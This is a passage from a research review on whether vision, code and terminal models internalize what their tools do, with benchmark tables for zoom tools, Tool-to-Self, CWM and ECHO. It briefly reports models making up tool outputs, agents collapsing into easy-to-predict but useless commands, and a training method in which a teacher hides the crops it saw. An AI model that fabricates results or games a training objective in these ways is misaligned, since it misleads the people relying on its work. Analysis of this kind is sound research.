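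Better traces might reduce the problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained a model to prefer solutions that use Python to support an argument instead of replacing it. The model's reasoning improved. With Python, its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than before this training and 3.0 points higher than without Python. They did not rewrite the resulting solutions for a tool-free student.

The objection is weaker for vision. People don't judge the distance to a bottle by writing out steps, so a depth tool doesn't replace written reasoning the way Python's search through the colourings does. The estimate alone may be enough to train the student, provided its layers can learn to produce it.

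### Keeping the tool in a small model

A small model may have too little capacity to absorb a tool's work, and may do better to learn to use the tool. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) compares students that keep a search tool and a code interpreter with text-only students that learn a teacher's written reasoning. With tools, a student with 0.5 billion parameters matched a text-only student with 1.5 billion, and one with 1.5 billion matched a text-only student with 3 billion. Students with tools at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters beat text-only students with 7 billion and 32 billion, respectively.

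This is good evidence that tools can make up for a model's small size, but it does not test rewriting, because the text-only students did not learn from rewritten tool traces. Some of the test questions were also information-bound, since they required facts that a small model has no room to store and a search engine can supply. Retrieved documents helped the text-only students on these questions, but not enough to match the students that ran their own searches.

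The SpatialCLI results also support this for questions that are mostly computation-bound. With tools, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 91.3% on SpatialCLI-Bench, 15 points more than the 27-billion-parameter student scored without them. Size made almost no difference when the students had tools, and raised the tool-free score only from 72.7% to 76.3%. The main advantage of the tool-free mode is that answers are shorter and don't have to wait for tool calls. The smaller student's answers averaged 274 tokens without tools and 2,480 with them, including the text that the tools returned, and each tool call took about three seconds during reinforcement learning.

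## Zoom tools in vision models

SpatialCLI's student model learned to work without tools from text that a larger model had rewritten for that purpose. More often, developers train a vision model by reinforcement learning with a tool attached and reward only correct answers, so the training never requires the model to do the tool's work itself. Among models trained this way, researchers have looked most closely for internalization in those that use the crop-and-zoom tool, which cuts out part of a picture and enlarges it.

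### How small details get lost

To zoom in, a model writes the coordinates of a box. Software cuts that box out of the original file and returns it as a new image, which the model reads alongside the full picture.

Zooming in helps because the model's software shrinks large pictures before an encoder divides them into small square patches and converts these into tokens for the language model. If a photograph 8,000 pixels wide shows a sign 80 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to 2,000 pixels leaves the sign only 20 pixels wide. Even if the sign is still legible, it contributes a token or two out of thousands, and the model can easily overlook it.

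*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by the size of the object or text that held the answer. All seven models tested were markedly less accurate when that object or text was smaller. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that two models were 11 and 12 points less accurate on small text than on large text, although both had trained on the same collection of questions. Cropping the picture to the relevant area helped most with small and medium text, which suggests that size itself was the problem.

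Wei and colleagues measured this effect with ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions about small details. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.9% of them correctly from the full picture and 63.1% when given only the relevant part. They call this 25.2-point difference the "zooming gap". The gap was still 23.0 points for a model in the same family with 235 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not close it by itself.

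### Separating tool-free gains from tool effects

Ma and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's vision models with a zoom tool on about 15,000 questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had never trained with such a tool before, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had. They tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks of fine visual detail, at 21 checkpoints including the start.

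Let W be with-tool accuracy, F tool-free accuracy and G the tool gap. Since G is defined as W − F, it follows that W = F + G at every checkpoint. Subtracting the values at the start of training from those at a later checkpoint t gives

W(t) − W(0) = [F(t) − F(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)].

This identity holds by definition, whether the comparison is between two checkpoints or two successive models, so it cannot show what caused the change in tool-free accuracy or the change in the tool gap. These are the average scores at the start and end of training, in percent and rounded:

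| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tool gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, without the tool | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, with the tool | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, tool gap | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

Ma and colleagues summarize training by adding up the absolute values of the two changes over all checkpoints. Changes in the tool gap made up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. At the end of training, tool-free improvement accounted for 15.0 of Qwen2.5-VL's 23.4-point gain, or 64%. For Qwen3-VL, the 0.22 mostly reflects a shrinking tool gap, which held back the with-tool score. Cui and colleagues, among others, therefore read the totals loosely when they cite them as showing that over 70% of the gains came from better tool-free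 ability.

Qwen2.5-VL's tool gap was negative at first partly because the tool's description distracted the model. When the researchers showed the untrained model the description but blocked the tool, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by 13 points in the same test. Some of what looks like learning to use a tool is therefore learning not to be distracted by its description.

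The tool gap also combines gains on questions the model can answer only with the tool and losses on questions it can answer only without it. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed in on a question it could answer without the tool, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% after. When it zoomed in on a question it could not answer without the tool, its success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. For Qwen3-VL, the error rate on questions it could answer without the tool fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, but the success rate on questions it could not answer without the tool also fell, from 41.1% to 36.6%. These success rates are harder to interpret because the questions a model still fails late in training are the more difficult ones. On the questions each model had failed at the start, zooming became substantially more successful.

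To see why rescues remained rare, the researchers examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed throughout, with or without the tool. It never zoomed on most of them, and in a sample of 100 of these cases, it should have zoomed in 82. When it did zoom, it chose the wrong area in 52 of 99 cases, and in another 37 it chose the right area but still answered wrongly.

### The same training without the tool

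Tool-free accuracy rose by about 15 points in both models, which could mean that they had absorbed the benefit of zooming. Measured from the starting models, the retained share is 88% for Qwen2.5-VL and 77% for Qwen3-VL. But the control runs, trained on the same questions without the tool, finished with almost the same tool-free accuracy:

| | Trained without the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|
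| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 67.8% | 68.1% |

Most of the tool-free gain therefore came from ordinary learning on the questions. Measured against the control run, Qwen3-VL's retained share falls from 77% to about 5%. The same ratio becomes meaningless for Qwen2.5-VL, because its control scored 64.4% without using the tool in training or testing, only about a point below the tool-trained model with its tool.

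The control does not rule out a small internalization effect of about a point, because the two versions' tool-free scores differed by nearly 2 points in one direction or the other at a typical checkpoint. The researchers also trained only the language model and kept the vision encoder fixed, so both versions could learn to make better use of what the encoder passed on but not to extract more detail from a picture.

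*Diversity Over Frequency* attributes a small advantage to early zooming, but its comparison is weakened because both agents, the one that could zoom and the one that could not, started from Mini-o3, a model already trained to zoom. The agent that could not zoom therefore missed only the latest practice with the tool, and both agents started with any skill that Mini-o3 had absorbed earlier.

The same experiment also suggests that the improvement does not come from more zooming. Rewarding the agent for using the tool kept its usage high but barely improved accuracy. The agent trained with an extra term that encouraged more varied attempts got the best results, even though its tool use also declined.

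### Testing whether the evidence survives

Averaging over whole benchmarks can hide internalization on the questions where it is possible. Cui and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether the picture, as the model receives it, still contains the evidence. They began with questions that a model got wrong by itself but right with a tool's output. For each one, they shrank the picture exactly as the model's software would, enlarged it again, and ran the tool on this degraded copy. They classed the question as computation-bound if the tool's new output still led the model to the right answer, and as information-bound otherwise.

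The test can err in either direction. A text reader built for sharp pictures may fail on a blurred copy that a well-trained vision model could read. A detail that survives the shrinking may also be lost inside the encoder, which the test does not cover.

Cui and colleagues then trained copies of one model by reinforcement learning, with and without tools, and tested them without tools. The internalization rate is the share of questions that only the tool-trained model solved in this test. For computation-bound questions, it reached about 0.19 partway through training and then fell to 0.14. For information-bound questions, it stayed at about 0.02. As the decisive detail got larger, the rate began to rise at about the size of one of the encoder's patches.

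When the pictures in information-bound questions had higher resolution, the model internalized those questions almost as well as the computation-bound ones. This is the best evidence for the paper's account, because the questions and tools stayed the same and only the amount of detail reaching the model changed.

The later fall from 0.19 to 0.14 suggests that skills a model absorbs by accident are not stable. The training rewards correct answers and does not require the model to keep a skill the tool still supplies.

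### Whether the two studies conflict

Ma and colleagues found almost no difference between tool-trained models and their controls, while Cui and colleagues found that a tool-trained model had internalized up to 19% of computation-bound questions. Both can be right, because the two studies count differently. Suppose that, of N questions, the tool-trained model alone solves a and the control alone solves b. Then

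internalization rate = a / N

difference in accuracy = (a − b) / N.

If each model solves 19 out of 100 questions that the other fails, the rate is 0.19 and the difference in accuracy is zero. The tool-trained model may have learned some things from the tool but missed others that the control learned by practising without it. Or the two models may succeed on different questions by chance.

Cui and colleagues treat the rate of 0.02 on information-bound questions as the noise floor, but this is probably too low for the computation-bound ones. Two models that each independently solve a share p of the questions would produce a rate of p(1 − p). This is about 0.02 if the evidence is missing and both solve only 2%, but about 0.19 if both solve 25%, even with no internalization. Real models trained on the same data tend to succeed on the same questions, so chance would produce less than this. Comparing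 two control runs with each other on the computation-bound questions would give a fairer floor.

The studies also cover different sets of questions. The internalization rate applies only to questions that a tool can repair, whereas Ma and colleagues averaged over all the questions in their benchmarks. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were repairable and computation-bound, a rate of 0.14 would add at most 2.8 points to the overall score, and less after subtracting the questions that only the control solved. A gain that small would be hard to distinguish from the differences of nearly 2 points that Ma and colleagues saw between checkpoints.

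### Training a model to predict what its tools return

Models internalize little from ordinary tool training, so Cui and colleagues designed Tool-to-Self, a method for internalizing tool skills. They used three tools: one that reads text, one that converts charts into tables, and one that finds objects and crops the picture around them. They trained only on questions that passed the degraded-copy test. When a question failed, they tried a higher resolution, and they discarded the question if it still failed. They also ran the tools on the degraded copies when producing training targets, so the model never had to predict details that weren't visible in its input.

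Training began with 10,000 traces, in which a 235-billion-parameter model had organized the tool calls and results into coherent reasoning. The model learned to write the calls and, through the separate loss term, to predict what the tools returned. In the reinforcement learning that followed, software ran every call at first, but the probability of running a call fell steadily to zero over the first 500 of 600 training steps. When the software didn't run a call, the model had to write the result itself and continue from there.

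This resembles what happened to the students trained on Python traces, which made up program outputs when they had no interpreter. The difference is that Cui and colleagues graded the invented results. The real tool still ran out of the model's sight, and the model earned

reward = correctness of the answer + 0.5 × similarity of its predictions to the real results.

A model can make an accurate prediction without being able to use it, so the researchers added a form of self-distillation. A second copy of the current model received the real tool results and acted as the teacher. At each token of the student's own response, training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. They left out examples where the teacher reached a wrong answer.

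The resulting model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 74.3 across 11 benchmarks when tested without tools. A control trained by reinforcement learning without tools averaged 70.8. Both started from the checkpoint already trained on the 10,000 traces, so the 3.5-point difference comes only from the reinforcement learning stage. The largest gap was on V*, a test of finding small objects, where the model scored 85.2% and the control 73.3%. But the control did worse on V* than the original Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 78.5%.

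Cui and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time. Similarity is the average match between the model's predictions and the real tool results late in training.

| | Average score | Internalization rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| No prediction of tool results in the first stage | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| No reward for similarity | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
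| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Neither of these two | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Tools withdrawn abruptly at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Penalty on tool calls instead of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |

The internalization rate has the same flaw here as before, but average scores rise and fall with it, so chance differences between models are unlikely to explain the pattern. Early practice at predicting tool results mattered most. Without it, the model entered reinforcement learning unable to produce useful predictions, and later rewards did not make up for this.

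Withdrawing the tool abruptly reduced the rate from 0.42 to 0.27. In multiplication, removing the written steps too quickly also lowered accuracy. Penalizing tool calls produced a rate of only 0.13, about what ordinary tool training produces unintentionally.

### New abilities or easier access to old ones

To check whether the trained model had gained new abilities, Cui and colleagues compared it with the original Qwen2.5-VL on three benchmarks, allowing up to 256 attempts per question. If training had only made correct answers more frequent, the original should catch up with more attempts, because a model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. The trained model was still ahead at 256 attempts on all three benchmarks, and on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, its lead grew with the number of attempts.

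By the standard of accessible support, this is evidence that training created some capability, at least within 256 attempts. But the comparison was with the original model, not the control, so it doesn't show that the tools were responsible. The trained model had also learned from 10,000 traces organized by a much larger model, and from reinforcement learning that would have taught it something even without tools.

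Models that still use tools remained ahead on some tests. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.2% with tools and the Tool-to-Self model scored 81.2% without them. On V*, Mini-o3 scored 88.2% with its zoom tool and the Tool-to-Self model scored 85.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that tools recover details the model never receives. That may be true of OCRBench, but it is less convincing for V*, where a model that Wei and colleagues trained from the same Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.0% without tools in the same set of tests. Most of the evidence needed for V* must therefore be available without tools to a model trained to find it.

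### Zooming only while writing the training questions

Wei and colleagues used the zoom tool to write better training questions and never gave it to the student model. Software picked out regions that contained an object and covered less than about a tenth of the picture. Large models then received only the enlarged region, wrote questions about it and answered them. The researchers kept the questions on which the answers largely agreed.

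A question that is clear for a close-up can be ambiguous for the full picture. "What colour is the bag?" has one answer if the close-up shows one bag, but not if the full picture shows a street full of people carrying bags. The researchers therefore drew a box around the same region in the full picture and told the student to answer about the boxed area. They dropped questions that were too easy for a small model and trained the student by reinforcement learning on the remaining 74,000. The tests had no boxes, so the student had to find the right area itself.

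The version based on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.1% on ZoomBench, up from 37.9% for the original model. On four other benchmarks of fine detail, it averaged 81.9% in a single pass, compared with 79.1% for the original model using its zoom tool. It was also about ten times as fast as models that zoom. On ZoomBench it outscored the two models that had taught it, which reached about 49% from full pictures. It can't have learned to do this by imitating how they read full pictures, so the close-ups must have contributed something.

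The student's accuracy on full pictures rose by 20.2 points, but not all of this gain came from getting better at finding small details. Accuracy on the enlarged regions, where the student no longer had to search, also rose by 10.3 points, from 63.1% to 73.4%. The remaining 9.9 points came from narrowing the zooming gap from 25.2 to 15.3 points.

A smaller experiment with 10,000 questions provides a useful control. The researchers had the large models write questions from the full picture instead of a close-up, then trained another copy of the same student. These are averages over six benchmarks, with the original model's average calculated from its published scores:

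| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.9 |
| Questions written from full pictures | 66.9 |
| Questions written from close-ups, no box | 68.0 |
| Questions written from close-ups, box drawn in the picture | 70.9 |

About 2 of the 6 points gained came from extra training questions of any kind, and 4 from zooming and marking the region with a box. Most of those 4 points depended on the box. ZoomBench is one of the six benchmarks, and its questions come from the same procedure as the training data. Without it, the advantage over the control falls from 4.0 to 2.3 points, which is still larger than the effect Ma and colleagues found when the student itself had access to the tool.

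This only works if the student can see the detail, so Wei and colleagues fed the pictures in at full resolution during training.

Other methods train the model to learn from a version of itself that sees the close-up. In *Vision-OPD* (2026), the teacher receives a crop containing the evidence and the student receives the full picture. The student writes a response, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, without an externally supplied correct answer. In the related method of *Thinking Without Images* (2026), the teacher also sees the enlarged images but is instructed never to mention them and to describe zooming as something it does mentally. The student therefore learns from text that fits a model with only the original picture.

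### Whether models use the images they request

If a returned image makes no difference to a model's answer, a small tool gap does not mean that the model has learned to do without the tool. It may never have benefited from it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by changing what the tool returned. Whenever one of six models zoomed in, it received a crop of the same shape from somewhere else in the picture. These are the results on V* for four of them:

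| | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did almost as well when the zoom tool returned the wrong part of the picture as when it returned the right one. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse than with no tool. These two often detected that the crop was wrong and called the tool again, and Mini-o3 reached its limit on tool calls in 84.8% of cases. When the researchers forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its normal level. The drop therefore overstates how much the two models normally gain from zooming, but it shows that they respond to the content of the crop.

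Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual crops. They compared the probability the model gave to the correct option with that of the most probable wrong one, just before and after each call. In DeepEyes, a real crop increased the correct option's lead by 0.41 on average and an irrelevant crop increased it by 0.36, so most of the effect came from making a call, whatever the call returned. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 for a real crop and almost zero for an irrelevant one.

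Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, most calls were unnecessary. In about 71% of its responses, either the model was already nearly certain before it zoomed or no crop helped. The researchers judged that only 21% of responses used the tool well, and these accounted for essentially all of the 6.9 points the tool added on V*.

Given these results, DeepEyes may have learned to find small details without zooming either from training with the tool or from the questions alone, as the controls of Ma and colleagues did. Its tool gap of zero on V* is consistent with both explanations, and only a control run of DeepEyes itself could distinguish them.

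### Training without the returned images

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the returned images during training as well. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 traces of tool use. One copy saw the images that the tools returned. The other saw a short text message in place of each image, in both training and testing. Across six benchmarks, the copy that never saw a returned image averaged 71.2%, 1.4 points higher than the other.

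Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the result arrives, which states what to look for and where. Removing the coordinates from a smaller set of training traces lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 73.1% to 66.3%, and removing the reasoning instead lowered it to 61.8%. If they are right, training with a zoom tool can improve how well a model does without the tool, even if it learns nothing from the enlarged images, because choosing where to look is already a skill in the weights.

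The original Qwen2.5-VL averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks when it answered directly, without any tool procedure, which was higher than either trained copy. Both copies did much better than the original model did when it had to follow the tool procedure, so they had learned the procedure, but neither had gained any accuracy overall. The comparison shows that the returned images did not help this training, but it does not show that such images cannot help. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training data and benchmarks, and they ran each experiment once, on one model.

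The choice of training questions may explain why the images so often go unused. If a model can answer a question equally well with or without zooming, a reward for correct answers gives it no reason to look at what the tool returns. Several members of the Tool-to-Self team tested this idea in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026). They paused a model partway through its reasoning and had it continue four times with a tool's result and four times without. If the result raised the success rate by at least half, they classed the question as one the tool could repair. Such questions made up half of the initial training mix. The team gave no reward for using tools, and periodically shifted the mix towards the kinds of questions where a tool result still changed the outcome. After training, the model still benefited from its tools on balance.

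## Models trained to predict what an interpreter or terminal returns

The Tool-to-Self model gained most from early training at predicting what its vision tools returned. Meta had already trained a model, the Code World Model (CWM), to predict what a Python interpreter returns, using far more data. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *CWM* that ordinary training on source code teaches a model what code looks like, but that a good programmer also has to know what the code does when it runs.

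### An interpreter's memory, line by line

CWM has 32 billion parameters. After general pretraining, it was trained on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of them from data made for this purpose. These included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The researchers ran each function on sample inputs and recorded its local variables at every line.

Take a function of three lines. The first defines f with an input a, the second sets b to a × 86, and the third returns b + 1. Calling f(47) produces this trace:

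| Event | Local variables | Line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Call | a = 47 | def f(a): |
| Line | a unchanged | b = a * 86 |
| Line | a unchanged, b = 4042 | return b + 1 |
| Return | | return b + 1, with the result 4043 |

Each row gives the variables just before the line runs. The model receives the source code and learns to predict the rest, including which line runs next. It therefore learns to write 4042 itself, the token a loss mask would normally leave out.

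The trace doesn't show the steps of the multiplication, so a model learns no more from that line than it would from a calculator's result. The trace does show what happens between lines, such as how often a loop repeats, which branch the program takes and which variables change. If a program multiplied column by column, its trace would contain every carry.

Copet and colleagues also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite traces as step-by-step prose. They dropped any rewrite that ended in a different result, which left about 75 million.

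A third set of data came from language models working as software agents, which edited files and ran commands to fix bugs. The observations were what the computer returned. In 45% of cases the researchers had planted the bug themselves, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. The rest were real problems reported on GitHub. The resulting 3 million trajectories include failed attempts, because these still show how the computer responds. The researchers masked a random half of the observations, which they describe as having limited diversity.

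### What the traces added

To measure the effect of each kind of data, Copet and colleagues trained several smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same first 6 trillion tokens and varied only the mixture used for the last trillion. CruxEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function, given its code and an input. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software.

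| Data in the last trillion tokens | CruxEval-O | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus Python traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The first row is the control for the second. A model that could run the code would score close to 100% on CruxEval-O, because the correct answers are the interpreter's outputs. Taking 100% as the with-tool score gives a retained share of (73.9 − 44.6) / (100 − 44.6), or about 53%. That is far more than the 5% for Qwen3-VL and its zoom tool, also measured against a control. However, the test conditions were favourable, because CruxEval-O consists of short functions like those in the training data.

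The new skill did not help the model repair software, at least at this size, since its SWE-bench score stayed level when the traces were added. Adding agent trajectories raised the score by 3.7 points, but they also trained the model to imitate the commands of larger models. Training a copy on the same trajectories with every observation masked would show how much of the gain came from predicting the observations.

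In another test, the full-size CWM had to judge whether a program stops or runs forever. It scored 94% when it could reason first, and so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size.

### Why CWM has two scores on the same test

CWM's best-known score on CruxEval-O is 94.3%, but Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, reports 85.0% for the same model. The model was answering in different ways. Copet and colleagues tested four, both before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning:

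| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Output only, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace, line by line | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in prose | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The 94.3% comes from reasoning in prose, which averaged 1,164 tokens per problem. Rahmani had the model write traces instead and stopped it at about 8,000 tokens, so 85.0% should be compared with 87.7%. The token limit explains less than one percentage point of the remaining difference, because only 0.8% of Rahmani's traces reached it. The different instructions in Rahmani's prompt may account for some of the rest.

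The table also shows how much CWM depends on writing out intermediate steps. In trace format, the same weights scored 87.7% with the intermediate lines and 58.1% without them. The model has mostly learned to run a program by writing out each step, which takes far more tokens than stating the result.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers masked the environment's tokens as usual and rewarded correct solutions to programming and mathematics problems. This training improved reasoning in prose by 11 points but left trace prediction almost unchanged.

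CWM can answer in trace format or in prose, and neither is always better. One CruxEval-O problem includes a line that subtracts 4 // 3 (4 divided by 3, rounded down) from the position of the letter "o" in "hosu". Python counts positions from zero, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. CWM wrote 1 in trace format, where it had to produce the value in one step, but got it right in prose by splitting the line into parts.

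In another problem, a loop keeps inserting elements into the list it is reading from. CWM's trace recorded the list after each change and ended with the correct answer. When the model reasoned in prose instead, it used 3 as the fourth element after that element had become 1, and its answer was wrong.

### Nested functions and long runs

Rahmani tested CWM on nested functions, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. With functions nested five deep, CWM solved all 70 problems involving numbers, true-or-false values, single characters, lists, sets or dictionaries. With so few problems, its true accuracy could be a few points below 100%.

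Strings of text were much harder. Rahmani first selected 15 string functions that CWM could almost always apply singly, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, accuracy should fall to about 91% for two nested functions and 79% for five. The actual figures were much lower:

| Functions nested | Accuracy | Expected from single-function accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
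| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Rahmani attributes this to the way language models divide text into tokens. The string "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into other tokens. When the model has to predict the result of splitting "a-.-.b" at each "-.", the token for "-." therefore doesn't appear in the string. Each function in a nested series also tends to produce a more unusual string than the one before, which may explain why errors build up so quickly. The tokenization explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require a similar model that processes text one character at a time.

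Some failures have a simpler cause, which is that the program computes several intermediate values on one line. When Rahmani rewrote the failed CruxEval-O programs to give each value its own line, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. Chance may have contributed to the gain, because only the failed programs were retested and the score could not fall. On the nested string problems, rewriting added only 3 to 5 points.

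To study long runs, Rahmani used programs that only reshuffle the values of five variables, with lines such as "a, b, c, d, e = b, c, d, e, a". CWM's accuracy fell as the programs grew and collapsed beyond 64 lines, mainly because it wrote a command that was not the next one in the program. Every later state then followed from the wrong command.

When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that CWM had to work out only the variables, the model reached the right final state 90% of the time after 128 steps. If errors are independent, that means more than 99.9% accuracy per step. CWM had learned the effect of these commands very well, but it often lost track of which command came next in a long list of similar lines. In a program without branches or loops, a few lines of ordinary code could keep track of this for the model, much as a program outside the chess network checked for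 repeated positions.

Models trained on Python traces made up the results of their code when they had no interpreter. CWM usually predicts the right result if the command is right, and its errors on long runs come from wrong commands.

### What it costs to write every step

In CruxEval-O traces, the variables and the line of code together take about 23 tokens per step, not counting the markers between them. CWM can handle about 131,000 tokens at once, enough for fewer than 6,000 steps. In the necklace problem described earlier, Python checked all 65,536 ways to colour 16 beads. A trace of that check would need about 3 million tokens, even at two lines of code per colouring.

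A model can save tokens by skipping lines when it predicts a program's execution. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to respond to the commands of a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause and inspect a running program. The model might have to predict the variables after a whole function call, or when the program reaches a chosen line. A model with 32 billion parameters predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands, and scored 83.2% on CruxEval-O. Skipping lines shortens the text, but the network's layers must still compute the combined effect of the skipped lines, and they can do only a fixed amount of computation per token.

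*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* bases a theorem on the number of tokens a strategy takes. It calls a strategy feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within a fixed token budget, which covers the prompt, the model's text, and the tool's input and output. A program that checks every whole number up to n takes a few dozen tokens however large n is, while checking the numbers in prose takes more tokens as n grows. For any budget, once n is large enough, only a model with an interpreter can use this strategy.

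The proof assumes that the budget stays fixed while the problem grows, and that the program's output is short, since a program that printed every number would use up the budget too. It also assumes that the model without a tool writes out each step. This last assumption can fail on small problems, as it did for the models that learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but it becomes more reasonable as problems grow.

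The theorem also concerns strategies, and a different strategy may reach the same answer within the budget, as the short recurrence does in the necklace problem.

The same paper also proves that a tool lets a model produce outputs it otherwise couldn't. The proof uses an imaginary tool called a random oracle, which assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model that can call the oracle always gets the right string, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for m = 20.

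A model could never internalize such a tool, except by memorizing its outputs one by one, because the tool follows no rule. Real interpreters follow rules, and CWM learned many of them. The paper treats cryptographic hash functions as practical counterparts of the oracle, but they are published procedures that a model could in principle work through step by step, given enough tokens.

Its experiments do show a large practical advantage for tools. On 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each, a version of Qwen3-8B with Python solved 15.4% that the text-only model never did, while the text-only model solved only 1.8% that the Python version never did. However, the Python version had also had reinforcement learning, while the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

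### Predicting terminal output during reinforcement learning

CWM learned to predict observations before reinforcement learning began. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added the prediction task to reinforcement learning itself. Its agents solve tasks in a terminal, where they type commands and read the computer's text replies. Ordinary GRPO training masks those replies, so the agent often learns little from a failed attempt, even if the terminal returned pages of file listings and error messages.

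ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_GRPO + λ × L_env,

where L_env is the average of −log p over the tokens of the terminal's output, and p is the probability the model gave to each token. The model already computes these probabilities during training, so the extra term needs no additional attempts and almost no additional computation.

The weight λ has to be small, and the researchers settled on 0.05. At 0.1 the agent's performance stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The researchers also left out the standard warnings that follow a badly formatted command, because the model memorized them within about 60 training steps.

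They trained three starting models for 500 steps each, with and without the extra term. One of them, OpenThinker, is a version of Qwen3-8B that had already imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The scores are the share of single attempts that succeeded:

| | Held-out training-style tasks | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ECHO | 63.7% | 5.2% |
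| OpenThinker, GRPO | 63.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker, ECHO | 73.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 60.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, ECHO | 65.0% | 10.8% |

On TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 difficult tasks, ECHO roughly doubled the scores of two models and barely changed the third. For Qwen3-8B, this meant 23 successes in 445 attempts instead of 12. The gains on the 100 held-out tasks are based on many more successes. On those tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO also matched OpenThinker with GRPO, without having seen any of the demonstrations.

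Shrivastava and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted the terminal's replies to another agent, the larger Qwen3-32B. GRPO alone barely changed this. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B's average loss per token on the held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. The improvement was smaller on tasks from other sources, from about 63% to 73% on one set. Part of the gain on the held-out tasks may therefore come from learning what the files and messages in this collection usually look like.

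Training with GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but barely improved its predictions of what the terminal would print. This is strong evidence that masked training can make an agent better at using a tool without making it better at predicting the tool's output. Similarly, CWM's reinforcement learning left its trace prediction unchanged.

ECHO's scores all come from agents with a working terminal, so they show that predicting a tool's output can help a model use the tool, but not what the model could do without it. Much terminal output also depends on information the model doesn't have, such as the contents of a file it has never read.

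In a final experiment, the researchers switched off the rewards and trained the best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model for another 100 steps on predicting terminal output alone. Its best checkpoint gained 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but lost 3.9 on a third set. To get the two gains, the researchers had to discard attempts that contained invalid commands. They suspect that the model did worse on the third set because the terminal output there contains less information about what the agent should do next.

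### Training on the wrong observations

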